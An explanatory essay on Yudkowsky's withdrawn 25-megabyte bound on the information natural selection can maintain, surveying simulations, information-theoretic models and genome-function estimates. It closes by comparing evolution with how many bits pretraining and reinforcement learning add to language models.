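Yudkowsky then wrote a Python program to settle the matter. As in MacKay's model, each pair has four children and the better half of the population breeds. With a mutation rate of 0.1 per gene, he expected selection to maintain 10 good genes, but it maintained 20. Wei Dai rewrote the program in C++ and ran it with 1,000 individuals, 1,000 genes and mutation rates from 0.03 to 0.14. The number of good genes selection could maintain varied as the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the number. Runs of 5,000 generations gave much the same result as runs of 300. With a population of 100, the numbers fell by about a third but still followed the inverse-square pattern. At a mutation rate of 0.005, where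 Yudkowsky's rule allows 200 good genes, the population kept 947 out of 1,000.

A later commenter reran Yudkowsky's program without sex. At mutation rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the population maintained 6, 12–13 and 27 good genes, close to the 7, 14 and 28 that the ln 2/*μ* formula gives, so Yudkowsky's reasoning was about right for asexual populations. With sex and random mating, the population maintained 20 at a rate of 0.1, and 25 or 26 if fit individuals mated with each other.

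### How one death removes many mutations

The rule "one mutation, one death" doesn't imply that each death removes only one mutation. A rough calculation on LessWrong's page shows why. If individuals carry *N* harmful mutations on average, the number varies between them by about √*N*. Removing the worse half of the population therefore lowers the average by about √*N*, which offsets about √*N* new mutations per individual each generation. New mutations arrive in proportion to the genome's length and the mutation rate. If the mutation rate falls to a tenth, a genome 100 times as long gains ten times as many new mutations per generation, and selection can remove them if individuals carry 100 times as many mutations on average.

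We can check this against Wei Dai's simulation, which used MacKay's model. In that model, each cull adds 0.62√(*Gp*(1 − *p*)) good genes when a share *p* of the *G* genes is good, and mutation at rate *μ* destroys *μGp* good genes. Gains and losses balance when there are *G*/(1 + 2.6*μ*²*G*) good genes. For 1,000 genes and a rate of 0.005 this is 939, within 1% of the 947 in the simulation. For very long genomes, the number levels off at about 0.38/*μ*². MacKay's 1999 preprint already contained the inverse-square relation, as a commenter pointed out to Yudkowsky.

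For humans, 1/*μ*² is 10¹⁶, millions of times the length of the genome. If all three billion bases mattered, each copy of the genome would gain 30 harmful mutations per generation, and the population would settle at an average of about 2,300 per copy. The standard deviation would be around 40, and culling the worse half would lower the average by 30.

The remaining puzzle was how one bit of selection could repair so many genes. Wei Dai compared it to a student guessing the answers to 100 true-or-false questions, with a friend who has the answer key but can send only one bit. If the friend sends the answer to one question, the student's expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If the friend instead says whether more answers are "true" or "false", and the student gives that answer to every question, the expected score is about 54, because the bit makes every answer slightly more likely to be right.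 A cull in MacKay's model likewise makes every gene slightly more likely to be right. The first cull improves 40 genes but adds less than half a bit.

The example of 2,300 mutations depends on truncation selection, which is unrealistically efficient. But selection doesn't need a sharp cut-off to maintain a long genome. Suppose that each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.1%, and again that all three billion bases matter. The average copy then carries 30,000 harmful mutations, and its fitness is e⁻³⁰, or about a ten-trillionth, of a perfect genome's. On the older reading of mutational load, the species would need trillions of young per parent to survive. But no individual has a perfect genome, and where survival depends on competition, animals only have to compete with others that actually exist. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction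 of the Human Genome*, therefore calculate the fitness of the fittest individual likely to exist. They find that the logarithm of fitness has a variance of *nμs*, which here is 0.03. The fittest of 10,000 individuals would then need only about twice the average number of offspring. Hledík and colleagues cite this work as showing that mutational load doesn't severely limit the functional share of the human genome.

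### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite the calculation. In his words, "only the math I tried to calculate myself should be regarded as having failed". He allowed that the program might have had a bug or that its assumptions might have been unrealistic. He still held that species gain about one bit per generation, because this rate fits the time evolution has taken and nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. He also still accepted Williams's view that a dog is no more complex than a dinosaur, and thought a fully meaningful genome would be hard to reconcile with a count of fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes.

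These reasons are weak. Nobody had measured how many bits any species gained, and Wei Dai suggested that gains might be slow simply because beneficial mutations are rare. We can learn little from the gene count about the DNA that controls when and where each gene is active. One commenter gave the example of collagen, a single kind of protein that needs separate instructions for each of its uses in skin, tendons, ligaments and muscle.

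The limit of about 1/*μ* functional sites was in the scientific literature before Yudkowsky used it, and Hledík and colleagues count it among the early results that later work overturned for species with recombination. But showing that selection could maintain more than 25 megabytes doesn't show that the human genome contains more.

### Sending messages by breeding flies

Watkins derived the inverse-square relation using a proper measure of information in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies breed over many generations, then releases the last generation. A colleague outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information she can reliably send this way is the channel capacity, which limits how much information selection can put into a genome.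 The colleague may catch only one fly because each animal has to carry the whole design of its species. If he could catch many, the prisoner could spread a message across the population in a single generation.

In the model, a genome is a string of *L* zeros and ones, and the message is a target string. In each generation, only the half of the flies that best match the target can breed, and then each site flips with probability *u*. When *L* is below about ln 2/*u*, selection can keep every site correct, which gives Eigen's limit again. On much longer genomes, selection can make each site only slightly more likely to match than not, but the total information is far larger, approaching 0.115/*u*² bits for large populations.

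At a mutation rate of 1%, for example, selection can keep about 69 sites exactly right, which gives 69 bits of information. With 40,000 sites, only 60% match the target at equilibrium and each site carries less than 0.03 bits, but together they carry about 1,100. Yudkowsky used the same 60% odds in his reply to Wei Dai. He was right that each such site carries little information, but a long genome can hold a great many of them.

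Without sex, the capacity is only of the order of (log *N*)/*u*, where *N* is the population size. To match sexual breeding, the size of an asexual population would have to grow exponentially with 1/*u*, which is impossible at realistic mutation rates. Watkins also simulated populations of 500 with genomes of up to a million sites and found the same large gap between sexual and asexual breeding at low mutation rates.

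The model overstates how much sex mixes genes, because each child draws each site from a random member of the breeding population, not from two parents. Watkins doesn't know whether evolution would produce genomes that spread information so thinly, or whether such genomes would last. He accepts that some DNA must be exact for an organism to live, and that Eigen's limit still applies to it. A bound of roughly Yudkowsky's size therefore still holds for DNA in which any error is fatal. Watkins suggests that the thinly spread information might instead govern development and gene activity, and might even use some of the DNA that looks like junk.

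### Smaller populations

Watkins's inverse-square result requires a population larger than about 1/(4*u*), where *u* is the error rate. For humans, *u* is 10⁻⁸, so the population would need more than about 25 million breeding individuals. Geneticists usually put the human population at nearer 10,000 for most of its history, so random drift would have removed much of the variation that the model relies on.

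Hledík and colleagues extend the result to smaller populations by asking how many bits selection can maintain for each bit of cost per generation. Strong selection maintains about ln 2/*μ*, in line with Eigen's limit. Weak selection with recombination maintains up to *N*/[*μ*(1 + 4*Nμ*)]. With *N* = 10,000 and *μ* = 10⁻⁸, the maximum under weak selection is about 10¹² bits per bit of cost, compared with 7 × 10⁷ under strong selection. Even a cost of 0.03 bits per generation would then allow 30 billion bits, five times the capacity of the human genome.

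They tested the formula by simulating 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each under weak selection. The population maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, or about 71,000 bits per bit of cost. This was close to the predicted 74,000, whereas strong selection at the same mutation rate would maintain only about 1,400. Without recombination, selection maintained less at any given cost. The advantage shrank once selection was strong enough to cost about 0.1 bits, because genes then began to interfere with each other's spread.

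Epistasis and linkage between neighbouring genes can both make information harder to maintain, and part of any real genome is under strong selection. Hledík and colleagues don't estimate the information in any actual organism. They proved a general upper bound on the rate of gain but have none for maintenance.

### How much of the human genome is functional

Biologists estimate how much of the genome is functional by looking for constraint, meaning DNA that has changed less than it would have without selection. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) compared pairs of mammal genomes to find sequence that selection had protected from insertions and deletions. Its figure of 8.2% is about 250 million bases, two and a half times Yudkowsky's maximum. The first estimates from comparing species were 5–6%, and even 5% is 150 million bases, which is still above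 his maximum.

*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) estimates that mutations can do harm at 9.0–9.2% of noncoding bases, or roughly 270 million bases. (Noncoding DNA, which makes up nearly all of the genome, doesn't specify proteins.) A comparison of 240 mammals found about 13% of bases under some degree of constraint. According to *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), a stricter threshold leaves 100,651,377 bases. This matches Yudkowsky's 10⁸ by coincidence, because the number depends on how much statistical confidence the researchers required. The ENCODE project's figure of 80% is much higher because the project counted DNA with biochemical activity, whether or not its sequence mattered to fitness.

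The excess over 10⁸ is too small to refute the bound by itself, since Yudkowsky's inputs were rough. In Aaronson's version of the formula, 250 million bases would need 2.5 bits of selection, or about 11 offspring per pair if selection were perfectly efficient. The theory and simulations are much stronger evidence against the calculation.

The number of constrained bases also doesn't give the number of bits. At two bits each, 250 million bases would hold about 60 megabytes, but many constrained bases carry less than two bits. Several different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, and the short sequences that switch genes on often still work with some letters changed or in a slightly different place. Peck and Waxman add that with strong epistasis, selection can preserve letters that did not become established through selection.

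Bases that show no detectable constraint may also carry information. Suppose each of the other 2.7 billion sites has two possible bases, and selection raises the chance of the better one from 50% to 55%. Each site then holds only 0.007 bits, but the total is about 20 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes. The figure for the human genome could therefore be above or below 25 megabytes.

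## What the limit says about evolution and AI as optimizers

In 2007, Yudkowsky quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what a billion years of evolution could not. The next day, his post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued that evolution's total output is "not necessarily" out of reach for intelligent designers, even though evolution has had nearly four billion years, because of the complexity bound. The bound removes one reason for thinking that designers can't catch up with evolution, but it doesn't show that they are better.

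In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a computer made of unreliable parts can correct errors faster than they occur, provided that the error rate is below some threshold. Errors therefore do not limit a computer's size. Aaronson wrote in the comments that if evolution never found such a method, then either computers should be able to surpass billions of years of evolution more easily than we might think, or 25 megabytes is enough for "pretty much anything".

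If 25 megabytes can specify a human being, a small program can be extremely capable, but we can infer little from its size about how hard it is to write. A random 200-bit password takes only 25 bytes to store, yet in practice no computer could find it by guessing.

Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's "core learning algorithms" must fit within 25 megabytes, though he accepted that an adult brain contains more information than the genome because experience adds to it. He later withdrew the 25-megabyte figure, which left the claim without support. A weaker claim needs no theory of selection, because the human genome has room for at most 750 megabytes and whatever people inherit through their DNA must fit within that. This limit doesn't cover what they inherit in other ways. Every embryo starts with the machinery for copying DNA already in place, and one commenter suggested that this machinery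 might be more complex than any genome.

### Arguments that need only slowness

Most of Yudkowsky's other arguments about evolution don't depend on the number. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a companion post from 2007, he attributed evolution's slowness to the poor odds that any new mutation faces. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, so one with a 3% advantage fails 94% of the time. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million bases, the same mutation recurs only about once in 100 generations. A copy that will succeed takes about 1,700 generations to appear, on average. This argument is sound for any one mutation, but it doesn't limit the total rate because many others can be spreading in the meantime.

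A year later, Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve. In *Observing Optimization* (2008), he treated the evolution of sex as a rare case in which the optimization process itself had changed. He expected sex to have raised both the speed of adaptation and how much information a species can maintain. He still thought Williams's idea of a maximum was good in practice, but admitted that he had made mistakes in describing the theory.

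The post also explains that the fossil record can't easily settle such questions, because biologists have no agreed measure of evolutionary progress. Williams illustrated the problem with the liver fluke, a parasite that first swims through water, then burrows into a snail, multiplies there, leaves for a blade of grass and matures inside a sheep. Its genome has to provide for all these stages, so by some measures it is more advanced than a mammal.

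In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky criticized plans to build AI without understanding intelligence, such as gathering enough computing power to evolve it. He granted that evolution would eventually work, but thought it might take a computer the size of the Moon. A commenter named Jeff objected that Yudkowsky was still using the mathematics of asexual reproduction, and that recombination speeds up such a search in proportion to the square root of the genome's length. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth, not on a calculation.

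That reply means the estimate can stand even though the 25-megabyte calculation fails, but Earth's history is a poor guide to how much it would take to evolve an AI. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence, and most of the time passed while animals grew up and bred. A programmer could select directly for intelligence and make the generations much shorter.

Yudkowsky returned to the size of the genome in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a later conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. He started from the genome's 750 megabytes and supposed that 90% of it is junk, which leaves 75 megabytes, three times the bound he had withdrawn. He gave a tenth of that to the brain, so 7.5 megabytes had to specify 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. Every inborn tendency, such as a knack for spotting cheats, therefore had to fit into a very compact code. AI developers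 mostly use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a much larger network to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky concluded that such training would not reproduce human morality. His argument relies on the small size of the genome and the difference between the two methods, so it would be the same if species gained hundreds of bits per generation.

### Goetz's argument from accelerating intelligence

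In the LessWrong essay *Information theory and FOOM*, Phil Goetz tried to make a forecast from evolution's history. ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive rise in an AI's abilities.) He measured genetic information by counting protein domains, the modules that make up proteins. About 64% of known domains evolved more than two billion years ago, before the ancestors of animals and plants split from bacteria. Goetz inferred that genetic information has grown more slowly over time while intelligence has grown faster, so each additional bit must produce more intelligence than the one before.

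For the sake of argument, he assumed that information *i* grows as the logarithm of time and intelligence grows exponentially with time. Intelligence is then proportional to e^(e^*i*), which rises extremely fast with *i*. He thought important scientific knowledge, by contrast, grows at best in proportion to raw information, and perhaps only as its logarithm. If an AI could turn information into knowledge as efficiently as evolution turns it into intelligence, it could learn vastly more from existing data than people have.

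Goetz called his own assumptions "irresponsible", and the double exponential comes entirely from two functions he had not fitted to data. Commenters also found problems with the 64%. Biologists are most likely to have found the domains that many groups of organisms share, and genes that jump between species can make recent domains look ancient. Another commenter thought much more of the information about how to survive lies in when each gene is active, which a count of domains omits. If brains evolved mainly by using old proteins in new ways, the slowdown in new domains is not evidence of how much intelligence each bit produces.

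Worden's limit came up when a commenter cited Yudkowsky's post in support of the essay. Goetz replied that selection can supply far more than one bit. If somebody splits a population into two groups at random and God says which is fitter, the answer is worth one bit. If God sorts *n* individuals into a fitter half and a less fit half, the answer is worth about *n* bits, because there are roughly 2^*n* ways to split them. This correctly counts the choices that selection makes, but few of those bits may end up in the genome. Sorting 1,000 animals this way takes about 1,000 bits, while the first cull in MacKay's model adds less than half a bit.

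Another commenter objected that Worden's limit applies to GIP, which is different from genetic information. According to LessWrong's wiki summary, the real problem is to find out whether natural conditions are closer to Worden's model or to MacKay's.

### Culture and learning within a lifetime

In *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Tyler objects more broadly that Worden, Haldane and MacKay all leave out culture and genetic engineering. People learn by trial and error and teach each other what they have learned. Genetic engineers can change a genome without any animal dying or failing to breed, so Haldane's cost doesn't apply to those changes. Tyler sees no overall speed limit, though the resources for experiments might eventually impose one.

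This widens the meaning of "evolution" but doesn't change Worden's limit on natural selection. It also fits Yudkowsky's conclusion, since culture and engineering are largely the work of intelligent beings and change quickly because they don't have to wait for selection.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) estimates how much faster human culture advances than biological evolution. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope argues that in most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

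Pope's figure treats a generation of selection as equal to a single update in one brain. If we instead assume that each brain update is worth one bit, which is not Pope's assumption, culture preserves about 120,000 bits from one brain per generation. That is 120,000 times Worden's limit, but only 200 times the 600 bits per generation that the bound of Hledík and colleagues allows for humans. Nobody knows how many bits a brain update is worth, so both ratios are only illustrations.

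The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to humanity's sudden rise after millions of years of slow evolution. Pope replies that humanity rose suddenly because culture began to preserve some of what brains learned. Before that, each brain went through billions of steps of learning for every step of selection, and the results were lost when it died. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly if AI systems took over AI research or sought out their own training data, but he wants forecasts to start from evidence about AI.

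*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls part of this history misleading, particularly the claim that animals' learning dies with them. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults. If other animals have culture, then having culture can't fully explain the rise of humans. But this doesn't make the inference from evolution to AI sound, since an event nobody fully understands is a poor basis for a forecast.

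### How many bits AI training adds

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much these parameters can store by training models on random data. Such data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from this and earlier work. At 3.6 bits, a model with 1.7 billion parameters could store as much as the human genome can hold, and one with 56 million parameters could store Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes.

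The largest models have far more capacity. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and trained on about ten trillion tokens. That gives it about 3 bits of capacity per training token, or about 5,000 human genomes' worth in total.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, adds information much more slowly. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that each attempt supplies on the order of one bit, regardless of its length. Since an attempt can run to thousands of tokens, a model gains about a thousandth as much information per token as it does from learning to predict text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way, made 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each supplied two thirds of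 a megabyte.

Even one bit per attempt is an overestimate when the reward only marks success or failure and the outcome is predictable. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, says that for most of training, an attempt yields much less information than supervised training does. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, each result carries only 0.08 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain. Natural selection is limited in a similar way, since much of what happens in an animal's life affects selection only through the number of its offspring.

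At Worden's limit of one bit per generation, selection would take about 130 million years to add R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits to a species with a new generation every 25 years. At 600 bits per generation, it would take about 220,000 years. This comparison does not appear in any of these sources. Any training run is far shorter than either time, but the size of the advantage is uncertain by a factor of 600. There is further uncertainty about how close evolution or the training run came to its maximum.

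The comparison also makes AI look better than it should, because R1-Zero's developers began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text. People wrote most of that text, so AI training builds on human brains and culture, which took evolution billions of years to make possible.

### Selection, storage and useful design

These comparisons mix three quantities. Bits of selection measure how much choosing was done, as in Goetz's example of sorting a population. Bits stored measure how much information a genome or model holds. Useful design is what the resulting organism or model can do, and it has no agreed unit.

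A small amount of stored information can make a large difference to ability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust a 7.6-billion-parameter model through only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions, also with 13 numbers, reached only 83%. Part of the gain may come from following the required format, because the unadjusted model scored 88% on the same problems in another set-up. Even in that set-up, adjusting 13 numbers raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%.

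The model already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed, and those 208 bits made it use that knowledge more reliably. Similarly, a change to one gene could restore an eye in Worden's moles because the design for it was still in their DNA.

Stored information can also be useless for the task. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same small add-on to a language model with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised learning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. They also hid two-digit secrets in some of the training answers. Supervised learning stored 92% of the secret bits, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never earned a reward for one.

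*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains why reinforcement learning works in a similar way. Reinforcement learning provides few bits, but they all concern success at the task, while most of the bits from predicting text concern details that don't affect it. Those few bits can quickly improve a model that already succeeds some of the time, but they are far too few to teach it a language from scratch.

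The same distinction applies to genomes. Aaronson imagined a programmer who can choose only *K* bits of a program, while the rest appears at random or follows from earlier code. Far more than *K* bits of the finished program might do something useful. Yudkowsky agreed that this can happen in DNA. If a mutation duplicates a gene and the copy then changes slightly, the species can acquire a second complex protein with much less selection than building one base by base would take. A species that already had most of the parts for a major new ability could therefore gain it in a few steps while staying within Worden's limit.
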